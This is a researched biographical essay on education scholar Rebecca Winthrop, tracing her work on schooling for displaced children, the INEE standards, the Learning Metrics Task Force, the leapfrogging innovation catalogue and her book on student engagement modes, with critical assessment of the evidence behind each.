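# Rebecca Winthrop: from education in emergencies to the Center for Universal Education and AI in schools

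## Training and work with displaced children, 1994 to 2009

Rebecca Winthrop directs the Center for Universal Education at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Reporters and officials turn to her on AI in schools largely because she led the Brookings task force on the subject. In *How to Rein in the Bad of AI* (2026), Winthrop writes that she and her colleagues examined more than 400 studies and interviewed more than 500 students, teachers, parents and technologists for the task force. Earlier, for most of the 2000s, she worked on schools for children displaced by war.

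### Degrees and first jobs

Winthrop earned a bachelor's degree in political science and public policy from Swarthmore College in 1996. She earned a master's from Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs in 2001, concentrating on human rights and humanitarian affairs, and a doctorate from Columbia's Teachers College in 2008. Her dissertation was titled "Schooling, Armed Conflict, and Children's Well-being".

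Her CV, published by Brookings, starts two years before the first of those degrees, with work at a banana workers' cooperative in Costa Rica. She assessed its management, prepared accompanying adult education materials and looked for fair-trade buyers in the United States. The next year she inspected labour and environmental conditions on plantations in Costa Rica for the Rainforest Alliance, which certifies farms. In 1996 she directed health education in five migrant labour camps in Oregon, then interned with UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, in Costa Rica and Madrid.

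From 1997 to 1998 Winthrop was a paralegal at an immigration law firm in Philadelphia, with a caseload of 300, mostly asylum and refugee petitions from Africa and Latin America. She helped clients prepare accounts of what had happened to them, often alongside a psychologist who specialised in trauma. In 1999 she ran basic education and English classes for 200 people in a New York welfare-to-work programme, mainly for Latina women who had few skills or could not read.

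Brookings credits her with 15 years in education for displaced and migrant communities before she arrived there in June 2009, and an older Brookings biography gives the same figure. Those 15 years go back to her work with the banana cooperative in 1994, so they include all the jobs described above. She held at least one of these jobs as an undergraduate, and the plantation inspections and legal casework were not education. Her work in the Oregon camps fits the description well, and the New York classes roughly fit it. Her work on schooling for displaced children began in 2001 and lasted eight years.

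### Why schooling came after food, water and shelter

Education in emergencies means schooling for children caught in war, displacement or disaster, and also the branch of humanitarian aid that provides it. The Inter-agency Network for Education in Emergencies (INEE), which joins aid agencies, UN bodies and practitioners, defines the field broadly in its *Minimum Standards for Education* (2024), from early childhood programmes to adult classes and from preparation before a crisis to recovery after it.

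In the 1990s, education in emergencies was hardly a profession. In INEE's *The Reunion*, three people who helped to found the network recall that most agencies did not regard schooling as life-saving. Presumably this was because emergency money goes first to preventing deaths in the next few weeks, and missing a term of school is not fatal. Schools also need a curriculum, salaries and recognised certificates, which normally come from a government, so schooling seemed like work that could wait until a government was able to do it. Few people inside the agencies were in a position to argue otherwise, because education staff were scarce and many had no qualification in the field.

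One argument for providing schooling during emergencies is that displacement can last for years, so children whose education is postponed may grow up before it resumes. INEE adds that school can protect children physically from exploitation, that aid workers can use it to find those who need food or medical care, and that some of what children learn there helps keep them safe, such as being able to read a landmine warning. In a 1996 report to the UN on children and armed conflict, Graça Machel recommended making education a priority in all humanitarian aid. Norway's foreign ministry accepted education as a fourth component of such aid, alongside food, shelter and medical care.

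The argument gained more agreement than funding. Two decades after the network began, Zubairi and Rose's *Humanitarian aid funding still failing education* described the "huge neglect" of education in humanitarian responses.

### At the International Rescue Committee

Winthrop joined the International Rescue Committee, a humanitarian organisation based in New York, in 2001. Her CV lists her as senior technical adviser for education for the whole period to 2009, but she signed a 2002 article as an education programme specialist, so she probably took the senior post later. Her team supported education programmes in about 20 countries. It trained local staff, helped them design and evaluate projects, and worked with education ministries, UN agencies and donors on what should happen after the emergency phase.

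Her main project there was the Healing Classrooms Initiative. Winthrop and Kirk (2004), in *Teacher development and student well-being*, trace it to an internal evaluation in 2002, when the Committee's field staff named teacher training as the first thing to improve. Jackie Kirk, the initiative's research associate, held posts at the University of Ulster and McGill University and became Winthrop's most frequent co-author of the decade. The two began by studying how teachers and pupils in the Committee's schools saw their own situation, rather than by introducing a new training course.

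They began in early 2004 in two places. One was the only primary school in a camp in northern Ethiopia for Kunama refugees from Eritrea, with 25 teachers and about 800 pupils. The other was 20 classes in five villages in Kabul province. Among the teachers, 92% in Ethiopia and 75% in Afghanistan did not consider themselves "real" teachers. Many had not chosen the work; their neighbours had nominated them because they had the most schooling.

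The most useful finding was that teachers remembered the Committee's "psychosocial" training in interviews but showed little sign of using it in class. Like many agencies, the Committee taught them about distressed children in a separate session covering child development, signs of distress and when to refer a child to a specialist. In their classrooms, Winthrop and Kirk saw teachers mostly lecture pupils on virtuous living and hard work. Winthrop and Kirk concluded that trainers should drop both the separate session and the word "psychosocial", and build the same ideas into lesson planning and classroom management. The Committee planned to do so. It still uses the Healing Classrooms name and now offers the training free to British schools with refugee and asylum-seeking pupils.

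The Afghan classes belonged to a larger project for more than 10,000 pupils in three provinces, in districts without a working government school. Teachers held the classes in homes or mosques and followed the government curriculum, with the education ministry's approval but not its funding. The classes mattered most for girls, whose families often would not let them walk even a moderate distance to school. Parents' conditions varied by village. Some accepted a male teacher they knew well, others insisted on a woman, and some refused mixed classes. An uncertified neighbour would therefore have been more useful in these villages than a certified stranger, and Winthrop and Kirk argued that authorities should formally recognise such "alternative qualifications".

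### INEE and its minimum standards

In her CV, Winthrop writes that she established INEE, working closely with peer organisations. Taken literally, this does not fit the dates. The idea took shape at the World Education Forum in Dakar in April 2000, where ministers from countries in conflict called on UNESCO, UNICEF and UNHCR to act together. Those three agencies convened a consultation in Geneva on 8–10 November 2000, where the 85 participants formally set up the network. INEE gives the same sequence in its own history. Winthrop had not yet finished her master's degree, and she worked at the Committee only from 2001, according to her CV. The founders who tell the story in *The Reunion* credit several colleagues by name, but not Winthrop.

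She did help build INEE, which was still very young when it settled on its full name in 2001. She later chaired its steering group and sat on its working group for minimum standards, and the Committee housed some of INEE's staff. Her current Brookings biography makes the narrower, accurate claim that she helped develop global policy, especially the standards. INEE now has more than 22,000 members.

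The standards date from 2003 and 2004. *The Inter-Agency Network on Education in Emergencies*, by Anderson and Roberts, describes a working group of 13 organisations that gathered views from over 2,250 people in more than 50 countries and held regional meetings in Nairobi, Kathmandu, Amman and Panama City. The group launched the standards in Cape Town in December 2004. Anderson managed the process from a post at the Committee. The model was the Sphere Project, which had already written minimum standards for humanitarian aid.

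The 2024 edition, the third, contains 19 standards, each with key actions and guidance notes. Seven are foundational and apply to the whole response: participation, resources, coordination, assessment, response strategies, monitoring and evaluation. The other twelve cover access and the learning environment, teaching and learning, teachers and other staff, and education policy. INEE cannot enforce the standards because its founders deliberately gave it no power over decisions or funds. Instead, agencies, donors and ministries can use them as a shared checklist for assessing programmes.

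In January 2000, shortly before the standards existed, the Committee began opening schools for Chechens who had fled to the neighbouring republic of Ingushetia. It had tents, few textbooks, untrained teachers from among the displaced, and classes of mixed ages. An agency following the standards in that position today would start by finding out, with the families, which children had no school (assessment and participation). It would see that most had none, because Ingush schools could take only a small share (equal access). It would need a safe site (facilities) and a plan to select, train and pay the teachers (recruitment, training and conditions of work). INEE counts an education as good only if pupils can meet certification requirements and move on through the system. So although it is easy to postpone, the agency would have to approach the Ingush education ministry early about curriculum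 and examinations, even if the first lessons were makeshift. The Committee had problems in Ingushetia because it left this until late.

### Two studies of displaced pupils

*The IRC's emergency education programme for Chechen children and adolescents* (Betancourt, Winthrop, Smith and colleagues, 2002) reported the first phase of research on those schools. Theresa Stichick Betancourt was a researcher at the Harvard School of Public Health, and the other three authors were Committee staff. *Stressors, Supports and the Social Ecology of Displacement* (Betancourt, 2005) describes the method in full. In the autumn of 2000, before Winthrop's listed start date, Chechen interviewers spoke with 57 adolescents aged 11 to 18 at the Committee's sites, in 26 individual and six group interviews. The researchers chose participants of varied ages, backgrounds and schooling. A survey of 184 displaced adolescents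 measured their distress and how close they felt to family, friends and community.

These teenagers lived in abandoned factories, garages and railway cars. They worried about idleness and "lost years", and all 26 who gave individual interviews brought up the importance of education. Many described the school as a place to go, be with others and think about something besides the war. But it also caused them stress, because the Committee had played down grades and formal tests to get started quickly and put children at ease. The pupils took this as another sign that their lives were abnormal. They wanted regular school, with examinations that officials would recognise. The Committee eventually obtained certification from the Ingush ministry.

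In the survey, a close and respectful relationship with family was most clearly associated with lower distress. Ties to friends and the community had a similar association, but it was too weak to be statistically significant.

The second study moved from sources of support to what pupils wanted from school. Winthrop and Kirk published it in 2008 in the *Comparative Education Review* as "Learning for a Bright Future: Schooling, Armed Conflict, and Children's Well-being". Its subtitle matches the title of Winthrop's dissertation. The study was part of the 2004 Healing Classrooms research and added a third site, Liberian refugee schools in Sierra Leone. Winthrop analyzed the same data again, including interviews with 101 primary pupils, surveys and group discussions, in "Understanding the Diverse Forms of Learning Valued by Children in Conflict Contexts" (2011), a chapter for a volume in tribute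 to Kirk.

She sorted the answers into three categories adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Technical learning is knowledge a child can use directly, such as counting money. Practical learning is knowing what others expect and how to behave with them. Emancipatory learning is knowledge for changing one's society, as when a pupil wants to end illiteracy in his tribe.

| Pupils who raised the theme in interviews | Ethiopia (48) | Sierra Leone (38) | Afghanistan (15) |
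|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy is important | 16 | 19 | 6 |
| Learning social norms | 10 | 19 | 11 |
| Changing one's community or country | 11 | 4 | 1 |

The Afghan children emphasised *tarbia* (good manners and moral character), which they saw as part of being recognised as a pupil. In Sierra Leone, some children wanted an education so that nobody could fool them. Winthrop used these answers to challenge both sides of an argument she had watched between two donor officials. One wanted to restore core subjects at once, and the other wanted expressive activities and emotional support. She argued that the children did not separate the two, and that learning was a large part of what made school good for them because it let them believe in a better future.

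### Whether schooling protects children

Neither study can show that school improved anyone's mental health. All the Chechen interviews took place at sites where the Committee ran a programme, so there are no settlements without one for comparison. In *Connectedness, Social Support and Mental Health in Adolescents Displaced by the War*, Betancourt calls the survey exploratory and cross-sectional, meaning that it measured everyone once. Family closeness may ease distress, but it is just as possible that distressed teenagers feel less close to their families. Interviewees may also have praised the programme out of courtesy, since the Committee's own education officer supervised the interviewers, most conversations took place in the school tents, and the 57 included all 15 of the programme's youth leaders. The complaints about missing grades and tests are therefore more believable than the praise.

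The 2004 interviews are good evidence of what pupils valued in Ethiopia and Sierra Leone, but the Afghan percentages are based on only fifteen children. The interviews left out children who had dropped out or never enrolled, who might have spoken less well of school. They also included no measure of well-being to compare with the children's answers. Winthrop and Kirk's boldest claim is that *believing* they are learning well supports children even if they are in fact learning very little. This is plausible, but interviews about children's hopes can't test it without such a measure. The claim also has the awkward implication that a bad school would pass as long as its pupils believed they were learning well.

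Later reviewers did not find the wider evidence much stronger. HEART's *Education for safety and well-being in conflict settings* relies partly on anecdote and observation for its account of the school environment.

A more basic criticism is that schools can put children in danger. *What the Russia-Ukraine Conflict Tells Us about Educational Resilience* points out that armed groups often use schools as bases and recruit children there, and that pupils may be attacked on the way to school. Gates (2014), in *Primary Schooling as Protective and Endangering*, treats schooling in the war-affected Gulu district of Uganda as both a protection and a danger, which seems right. Winthrop's own material supports this view. In the Sierra Leone camp, men exploited girls' wish for an education by promising to pay their school fees in return for sex, and then often broke the promise. She and Kirk had already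 published a chapter in 2006 on the sexual abuse of girls in West African refugee schools. They proposed putting a female assistant in the classroom.

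## Brookings and the Center for Universal Education from 2009

In 2009 Winthrop moved from running aid programmes to advising the governments, donors and UN agencies that decide on them. The Center for Universal Education had been part of the Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, since 2002. Its director, Gene Sperling, left in 2009 to advise the US Treasury Secretary, and the Center moved to Brookings. In its launch notice, Brookings named three co-directors: Jacques van der Gaag, a development economist from the University of Amsterdam; David Gartner, who studied international institutions and foreign aid; and Winthrop, who was to cover displacement, armed conflict and fragile states.

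Winthrop's Brookings CV lists her as director from 2009 to the present, but she began as one of three co-directors. Brookings called her director in 2017 and 2018, before 2019, the year some accounts say she became director. A 2019 OECD biography called her co-director, and Brookings called her director again in 2022. She has led the Center since it came to Brookings, apparently sometimes alone and sometimes with others. By her own count, it grew in that time from five people to about 25 staff and affiliates.

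### From enrolment to learning

When the Center moved, the main international target for education was to enrol every girl and boy in primary school, which UN members had adopted in 2000 as part of the Millennium Development Goals. Enrolment is fairly easy to count, but a child can sit in a classroom for years and learn very little. The economist Lant Pritchett documented several countries where pupils' reading and arithmetic barely improved with each extra year. The Education Commission, an international group chaired by the former British prime minister Gordon Brown, later estimated that three-quarters of the children likely to miss basic learning outcomes in 2030 were in school.

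The Center's slogan was "access plus learning", and the Hewlett Foundation funded its effort to get both into the goals that would replace the Millennium Development Goals in 2015. Winthrop had earlier asked children in refugee camps whether they felt they were learning. She now wanted governments to find out how much children were actually learning.

### The Learning Metrics Task Force

The Center and the UNESCO Institute for Statistics, which compiles the UN's education data, convened the Learning Metrics Task Force in July 2012, with Winthrop as a co-chair. The task force's 30 member organisations included governments, UN agencies, donors and civil society groups. Its working groups included 186 technical experts, and more than 1,700 people from 118 countries took part in its consultations.

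The members first discussed what children should learn and left measurement until later. A volunteer group drafted a list and sent it out for comment. In Brookings' *At the dawn of Sustainable Development Goal 4*, Center staff recall that respondents "essentially ripped our ideas to pieces" and suggested topics ranging from how to use a refrigerator to how to love. Respondents most often asked for breadth, because too many school systems focused only on literacy and numeracy. The task force settled on seven domains: literacy and communication, mathematics, science and technology, the arts and culture, physical well-being, social and emotional skills, and the way children think and approach learning.

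Measurement caused more disagreement, as Center staff describe in Brookings' *The Learning Metrics Task Force Proposes Six Areas of Measurement*. At a meeting in Dubai in February 2013, some members feared that picking a few domains for global tracking would lead ministers to neglect the rest. Others replied that unless educators offered a handful of clear goals, people outside education would choose for them and might leave learning out. Members also argued about tests. International assessments such as PISA, which tests 15-year-olds, produce comparable scores, but a country could pay up to $250,000 to enter, plus the cost of running the tests. Where most children cannot read the language of the test, the scores are also of little use to a minister deciding what to fix.

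The compromise covered six areas: access and completion, exposure to all seven domains, readiness for primary school, reading, the use of numbers, and adaptable skills such as collaborative problem-solving. The final version of September 2013 had seven areas. According to Brookings' *Global Task Force Calls for Action*, the proposals by then included an indicator of the skills and values young people need as "citizens of the world", and a single "learning for all" statistic that combined access, completion and reading.

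Some of this is recognisable in the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in September 2015. Indicator 4.1.1 is the share of children who reach at least minimum proficiency in reading and mathematics in grade 2 or 3, at the end of primary school and at the end of lower secondary. The UNESCO Institute for Statistics, the Center's partner in the task force, is responsible for monitoring it. Indicator 4.2.1, on early childhood development, resembles the task force's school readiness measure. In Brookings' *The Sunset of the LMTF*, Center staff say they achieved their aim of getting learning into the goals. They argued for it early and brought many of the relevant organisations together. But those organisations had their own reasons to want it, and nobody can say how the goals would have read without the task force.

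The call for breadth had less success. The people consulted had asked for more than reading and mathematics, but the main learning indicator covers only those two. Even these data are hard to collect. In October 2023 the UN's expert group on indicators recommended demoting the early-grade part of indicator 4.1.1, which put that part at risk of deletion. Devex's *An SDG indicator on education is safe but the fight isn't over* reports that it survived. The early childhood indicator was short of data too. The World Education Blog (2024) put its coverage below the 40% that the expert group requires.

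Some task force members had publicly criticised the project for focusing on global politics and forgetting teachers. The Center responded with a second phase, in which 15 "Learning Champions" tried out the recommendations in their own education systems (Anderson and Muskin, 2018).

Winthrop also chaired the technical advisory group of the Global Education First Initiative, which UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon started in 2012. The group helped frame the initiative's three priorities of access, quality and global citizenship.

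### Girls' education and the "100-year gap"

*What Works in Girls' Education: Evidence for the World's Best Investment* (2015), which Winthrop wrote with Sperling, the Center's former director, mainly argues that educating girls improves health and income as well as learning. It also reviews ways of getting girls into school and keeping them there, such as lower costs and shorter journeys. In 2017 Winthrop again cited evidence for the health benefits. Health researchers had found that 8.2 million more children were surviving past the age of five than in 1970, and attributed 4.2 million of these to women's increased education. The share is uncertain because incomes and medical care improved over the same decades, but even a much smaller one would be a strong argument for educating girls.

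Eileen McGivney, a research associate at the Center, wrote several papers with Winthrop in these years, starting with *Raising the Global Ambition for Girls' Education* (2014). In *Why Wait 100 Years?* (2015), they estimated that poor countries would need about a century to reach the education levels rich countries have today. Within sub-Saharan Africa, all the richest boys would be completing secondary school by 2041, and all the poorest girls 70 years later. These figures assume the current pace continues, so they are more useful for showing how slow progress is than as a forecast.

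Robinson, Winthrop and McGivney discussed the gap again in *Millions Learning* (2016), a study of how successful programmes grow. In 2017, Winthrop, McGivney and two colleagues published a Brookings background paper on innovation and technology for the Education Commission. This paper was the forerunner of the leapfrogging work.

### What leapfrogging means

Winthrop dates her interest in leapfrogging to a "crisis of conscience" around 2014. In her introduction to an excerpt from *Leapfrogging Inequality* (2018), which she wrote with Adam Barton and McGivney, she recalls wondering whether her work on reform was only tinkering "around the edges". Barton was a research assistant at the Center, and McGivney had left by then. Much of the book comes from *Can We Leapfrog?*, a report the three published in 2017.

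The usual example of leapfrogging is the many African countries that went straight to mobile phones without building extensive landline networks. School systems, by contrast, have tended to get children into school first, then improve the teaching of core subjects, and only then ask whether the lessons are relevant to pupils' lives. Winthrop wants poor countries to work on all three together. The two problems she names are "skills inequality", the gap between what rich and poor children learn, and "skills uncertainty", the difficulty of knowing what today's pupils will need as adults.

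In 2017 Winthrop and her co-authors defined leapfrogging as any practice, old or new, that reduces educational inequality much faster than the projected 100 years, or that prepares children for an uncertain future. In the book's opening chapter, Winthrop expects a practice to do both. She calls partial progress a "hop" if it reduces only inequality and a "skip" if it lays the groundwork for both. Can't Wait to Learn, which uses games on offline tablets to teach out-of-school Sudanese children to read and count, is an advance in Sudan. It would do little for Argentina, where most children already go to primary school and learn the basics.

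These stages form a "leapfrog pathway", in which the first four rows below count as essential and the other four as useful support. Each stage adds to the one before, so a school at the last stage still has some lectures.

| | Hop | Skip | Leap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What pupils do | Remember and understand | Apply and analyse | Evaluate and create |
| Teaching | Lectures | Discussion and group work | "Playful" learning, driven by pupils' questions |
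| Moving up | By age | Sometimes by ability group | Individually, after mastering the material |
| Who vouches for skills | Schools | Schools, with employers' advice | Employers and universities directly |
| People | Licensed teachers | Teachers with some helpers | Parents, peers and employers too |
| Places | School | Mostly school | Many settings |
| Technology | Replaces an older tool | Improves on it | Makes new tasks possible |
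| Data | For compliance | To improve programmes | To adjust teaching as it happens |

One objection is that school systems should teach the basics first. If a ministry cannot yet teach reading, a campaign for creativity may mostly benefit children who already read well. Winthrop and her co-authors take this seriously, but reply that teaching in stages produces a new inequality. They compare Madagascar, where 30% of children do not finish primary school, with Finland, where schools were starting to teach through themes that pupils help to design. They argue that by the time Madagascar has mastered the old model, Finnish children will have moved on. This is a good argument against putting off the broader skills indefinitely, but it does not show that Madagascar's teachers, only 15% of whom had professional training, could teach the basics and the broader skills at once.

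### The catalogue of innovations

To see what was already happening, the team combined lists from organisations that look for new ideas in education, such as Ashoka, a network of social entrepreneurs. There were 15 lists according to the 2017 report and 16 according to the book's introduction. The combined catalogue covered 2,855 programmes, schools, policies and products in 166 countries. The team accepted whatever the list-makers called an innovation and coded each entry from public information. More than two-thirds of the listings came from Ashoka, the Center for Education Innovations and the technology index EdSurge, so the catalogue reflects those organisations' preferences.

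Nearly three-quarters of the entries used playful learning, and 57% were for marginalised children. Only 23% aimed to improve teachers' skills, which surprised the authors because better teaching is central to their pathway. Just 15% let pupils advance more flexibly than by age, and 2% involved employers or universities in certifying skills. Governments ran 12%. Given Winthrop's earlier career, the most awkward gap was in education in emergencies. About 4% of entries (119) were specifically for displaced children or those affected by conflict. The authors suspect that people in that field use the word "innovation" less. INEE, for instance, listed more than 1,000 tools and resources without describing them as innovations.

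One entry was Mindspark, an adaptive computer program for mathematics and Hindi from India. In *Brookings created a blueprint to help countries around the world*, the journalist Jenny Anderson (2018) describes a girl in Rajasthan who scored well on multiplication but could not fold a square into eighths in a virtual origami exercise. The program inferred that she had memorised her tables without fully understanding them, and gave her a multiplication game. At Mindspark's after-school centres, children spent half of each 90-minute session on the program and half on homework in small groups. In a randomised trial, children who attended for four and a half months improved more than twice as fast as those who did not. The program cost about $2 a month per child.

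This is much better evidence than most entries had, but the trial tested the whole session, including the group work. It measured mathematics and Hindi, not the broader skills a "leap" requires, yet the authors put Mindspark in their top category for technology. They quote gains of 1.04 and 1.23 standard deviations over six months without adequately explaining why these are far larger than education trials usually find.

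### Whether the innovations work

Winthrop acknowledges that the catalogue does not show that its innovations work: "just because something is innovative, does not mean that it is good". Only about a third of the entries, just over 900, had published any evidence of effectiveness. The authors call their definition of evidence "extremely generous", since it included a programme's written statements about its success. Of the entries that published anything, 57% relied on internal data. Only 2% published figures on cost-effectiveness. About a third of the catalogue came from lists that required some evidence of impact, yet fewer than 40% of those entries made it public. The authors therefore think part of the problem is that innovators keep their evidence private or give publishing it low priority. They urge innovators to evaluate their programmes and publish the results, including costs.

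That is sound advice, but it is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that children are taking part in new approaches "with impressive results". The book's first case study is the Indian village of Bhaumau, where children learned in small groups with tablets from the charity Pratham, and soon hacked most of the passwords. Pratham reported an 11% improvement in core academic skills within three months, with no mention of a comparison group. Pratham's better-tested programme, Read India, groups children by reading level instead of age. Randomised trials support it, but it is only halfway along the pathway because it sorts children into groups instead of letting each advance alone. The catalogue is a useful guide to what reformers were trying and what they neglected, but much weaker evidence that a programme at the far end of the pathway teaches more than one in the middle.

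### Classroom technology before generative AI

Winthrop had written about technology in schools since *A New Face of Education* (2012, with M. Smith), which covered classrooms in developing countries. Her views are clearest in the leapfrogging work, which treats technology as a support that good teaching can do without. She and her co-authors quote the education technology specialist Michael Trucano, who described the usual approach as "dump hardware in schools [and] hope for magic to happen". One school near Bhaumau had added a room of desktop computers, where pupils followed the instructor's directions and filled in a workbook about the keyboard layout. Just over half of the innovations that Winthrop and her co-authors catalogued used technology, and they judged that only 20% of these used it to do something new.

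They were optimistic about that fifth, which included a science tutor whose AI coach, Rex the Dinosaur, helped pupils through virtual experiments when no teacher was available. They also cited Linda Darling-Hammond and colleagues' review of technology for struggling students in the United States. The review found that drill exercises did little for these students, who gained more from interactive programs that gave immediate feedback and let them create something.

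The catalogue also included Algebrator, a program that solves a pupil's textbook problems step by step. Winthrop and her co-authors place it at the start of the pathway because it helps only with remembering and understanding. They do not discuss whether pupils might copy the steps and learn no algebra. Their main complaint about technology was that it changed too little. In May 2020, with schools closed by the pandemic, Winthrop published "5 Traps That Will Kill Online Learning (and Strategies to Avoid Them)", a title that suggests she still thought the problem was how schools used technology.

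### Families and school systems

The closures also made parents much more important to schooling, and Winthrop turned to how families and schools work together. In 2020 she and colleagues surveyed parents in Botswana. She published a "playbook" on family engagement in 2021 and led a network across 12 countries that included 32 governments. This followed from the leapfrogging work, because parents can block a reform. Jenny Anderson had pointed out in her article on the book that parents are also voters and rarely like experiments with teaching. Winthrop next wrote for ministers who wanted to rebuild after the pandemic. *Transforming Education Systems* (Sengeh and Winthrop, 2022) set out why and how to change a whole system, ahead of a UN summit on the subject that September. David Sengeh was then Sierra Leone's minister for schools and its chief innovation officer.

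## Jenny Anderson and The Disengaged Teen

Winthrop's work with families had convinced her that parents resist school reforms partly because educators rarely show them what good learning looks like. During the school closures of 2020, she discovered that she herself had misjudged which of her two sons was engaged in school, as she told Thomas in *Coaching kids to be better learners*. The one with top grades lost all motivation when his school switched to pass/fail marks, while the one who had struggled did well. She reasoned that if she could not tell, most parents could not either. She wanted to help them and thought storytelling would have to be part of it.

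Winthrop approached Jenny Anderson, the journalist who had covered the leapfrogging work in 2018. Anderson had been a finance reporter for many years, including at The New York Times. She moved to the paper's education desk, found that it mostly covered disputes like the one over charter schools, and left for the news site Quartz to write about how children learn. In Tilt Parenting's *Rebecca Winthrop & Jenny Anderson on Disengaged Teens*, she recalls at first turning Winthrop down because she had already written one book and remembered how hard it was. According to Zibby Media's *Jenny Anderson & Rebecca Winthrop, THE DISENGAGED TEEN*, the two first planned a book about school design. They ended up writing mainly for parents.

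Anderson and Winthrop seem to have divided the work roughly by profession. Anderson had been interviewing teenagers and their families in depth since 2022, while Winthrop's Center analysed the surveys with a partner organisation. But both describe the interviews as joint work, and Winthrop did some herself.

Anderson and Winthrop's *The Disengaged Teen* came out on 7 January 2025. Brookings says the book took five years of investigation, but Anderson and Winthrop refer to three years of research in the British edition. Brookings is probably counting from the school closures, and Anderson and Winthrop from the start of Anderson's interviews.

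### Engagement and agency

*The Disengagement Gap* (Winthrop, Shoukry and Nitkin, 2025), a Brookings report published alongside the book, defines engagement as "what young people do with their motivation". Winthrop gives the example that she may be motivated to learn to cook Thai food, but she is not engaged until she starts a class. Researchers usually divide engagement into behaviour (attending, handing in work), emotion (interest, a sense of belonging) and thought (concentrating, connecting ideas). A pupil can have one without the others, for instance by attending every lesson but thinking about something else.

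Anderson and Winthrop add agency to these, meaning the student's influence on the learning. They take the idea from Johnmarshall Reeve, a psychologist who calls it "agentic engagement" and defines it as a student's "constructive contribution into the flow of instruction". Asking to work with a partner, or to add a drawing to an essay, would count. Some academics regard this as part of behaviour or thought and see no need for a fourth category. Winthrop and her co-authors mention the dispute and side with Reeve because of his experiments. Winthrop also uses "agency" more broadly, for the ability to set meaningful goals and find the resources to meet them. She thinks this ability matters more now that AI can answer so many questions.

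### The four modes

The four modes of engagement describe how students approach learning. Anderson and Winthrop arrange them on a grid, with engagement on one axis and agency on the other.

| Mode | Behaviour | Thought | Emotion | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resister | Avoids or disrupts work | Disengaged | Disengaged | High, but directed away from learning |
| Passenger | Does the minimum | Disengaged | Disengaged, often bored | Low |
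| Achiever | Works hard | Engaged | Sometimes engaged, often stressed | Low: does what teachers ask |
| Explorer | Works hard | Engaged | Engaged | High: helps to shape the learning |

Anderson and Winthrop developed the modes from a literature review and interviews with more than 50 researchers, over 30 educators, over 30 parents and carers, and almost 100 young people in England and 15 American states. They also drew on the work of Amy Berry, an Australian researcher who had used teachers' descriptions to build a scale from disrupting one's learning to driving it. Halfway through the interviews, they began asking people for feedback on a draft of the modes. They found the young people by snowball sampling, in which participants help researchers find more participants, so the interviews are useful for describing the modes but cannot show how common each one is.

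Suppose a science teacher asks for two pages on how tornadoes form. A student in Resister mode doesn't write the pages, or jokes through the lesson until the teacher sends him out. In Passenger mode, he paraphrases the textbook the night before the assignment is due and stops at the end of page two without checking his work. In Achiever mode, he asks what would earn an A, reads more than he has to and follows the marking criteria exactly. In Explorer mode, he asks whether he can write about why forecasters missed a nearby tornado, which still requires him to learn how tornadoes form.

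The Passenger and the Achiever may get the same grade if the work is easy. Announcing that the report no longer counted would reveal more about students' motives. A student in Achiever mode would lose his main reason for writing it, much as Winthrop's son did, but one in Explorer mode would still want to know about the forecast.

Resister mode fits the definitions less well. Reeve's agentic engagement has to be constructive, so Winthrop and her co-authors describe resisters as disengaged in every respect. But Anderson told Moon, in *Jenny Anderson on Student Disengagement and What to Do About It*, that resisters are agentically engaged. The grid makes sense only if agency means any kind of initiative, even unhelpful initiative. The practical advice still holds, because resisters already take initiative and adults need to find out what is wrong and redirect that initiative. The Dispatch's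 *Teaching for the Age of Agency* (2025), a favourable review, retells the book's story of Tevin, who misbehaved in class but taught himself architectural software at home. He did much better in an experimental programme where he designed a meeting space for the school and helped his town rebuild a footbridge.

### Top grades and no risks

It is harder to classify a student who gets straight As but never chooses a topic or a course she might do badly in, because her grades do not show which mode she is in. If she finishes everything in ten minutes without thinking, she is in Passenger mode and the work is too easy for her. If she studies for hours and wants exact instructions, she is in Achiever mode. One such student told Anderson and Winthrop that she most hated it when teachers did not say exactly how to get an A.

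Anderson and Winthrop probably worry about students in Achiever mode more than their teachers do. They describe "unhappy achievers", who come to feel that they matter only if they perform well. The Dispatch reports that the book cites research on students with strong academic records but low emotional engagement. These students were among the most depressed, and they dropped out of college about as often as the most apathetic students. That is a good reason to look beyond grades, but the finding does not apply to every hard-working student. Anderson overstates the risk when she tells Moon that achievers typically have the highest rates of mental health problems. A girl who enjoys chemistry and is content to follow the syllabus is also in Achiever mode, and she does not need help. Winthrop accepts that achievers can be happy, and that they learn to organise themselves and set goals.

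Anderson recommends giving students who avoid risk more opportunities to take risks in learning. An ungraded project might be a start, although Anderson and Winthrop's description of these students suggests they may not see the point of one.

Anderson and Winthrop call these modes rather than types of child because the same student changes with the setting. A teenager may be a Passenger in mathematics and an Explorer in the chess club, or resist everything at school but work like an Achiever to pass a driving test. If the setting matters that much, adults can help by changing it. A fixed label would imply that the fault lies in the child. They also warn that a student who stays in Resister mode too long may adopt it as an identity.

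They do not always keep to this. They write that close to half of middle and high school students "primarily operate" in Passenger mode, and that "Achievers love guidelines". In *Of Note*, an otherwise admiring review from a school in Rhode Island, Gold (2026) calls the scheme a typology and points out that the modes overlap, since some resisting looks a lot like exploring.

### What students said and what parents believed

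The student survey belongs to Transcend, a non-profit that helps schools redesign themselves. Two of the report's three authors work there. Between October 2021 and March 2024, 66,662 pupils in grades 3 to 12 (roughly ages 8 to 18) answered the survey. The analysis used 30 questions, most of them statements such as "At my school I get to develop my own ideas", which pupils rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). From August 2023 to March 2024, the survey company Qualtrics asked 1,895 parents 20 similar questions.

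The gap was wide by tenth grade, when pupils are about 15:

| Tenth grade | Students who agree | Parents who agree |
|---|---|---|
| Loves school | 26% | 65% |
| Learns a lot | 44% | 72% |
| Learns things of interest | 29% | 71% |
| Develops own ideas | 33% | 69% |
| Uses thinking skills, not just memory | 42% | 78% |
| Feels a sense of belonging | 39% | 62% |

Younger children were much happier. In third grade, 74% said they loved school and 86% said they learned a lot, and their parents' answers about learning were almost the same. Parents of older pupils noticed a decline but underestimated it. Winthrop told Peetz Stephens (2025), in *Parents Think Their Kids Are Learning a Lot at School*, that this was not the parents' fault, because teenagers say school was "fine", the grades look acceptable and the conversation ends there. Teachers seem to have a more accurate view. When Lee Jenkins,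 an education consultant, asked 3,000 of them what share of their students loved school, their estimates closely matched the students' answers in Transcend's survey.

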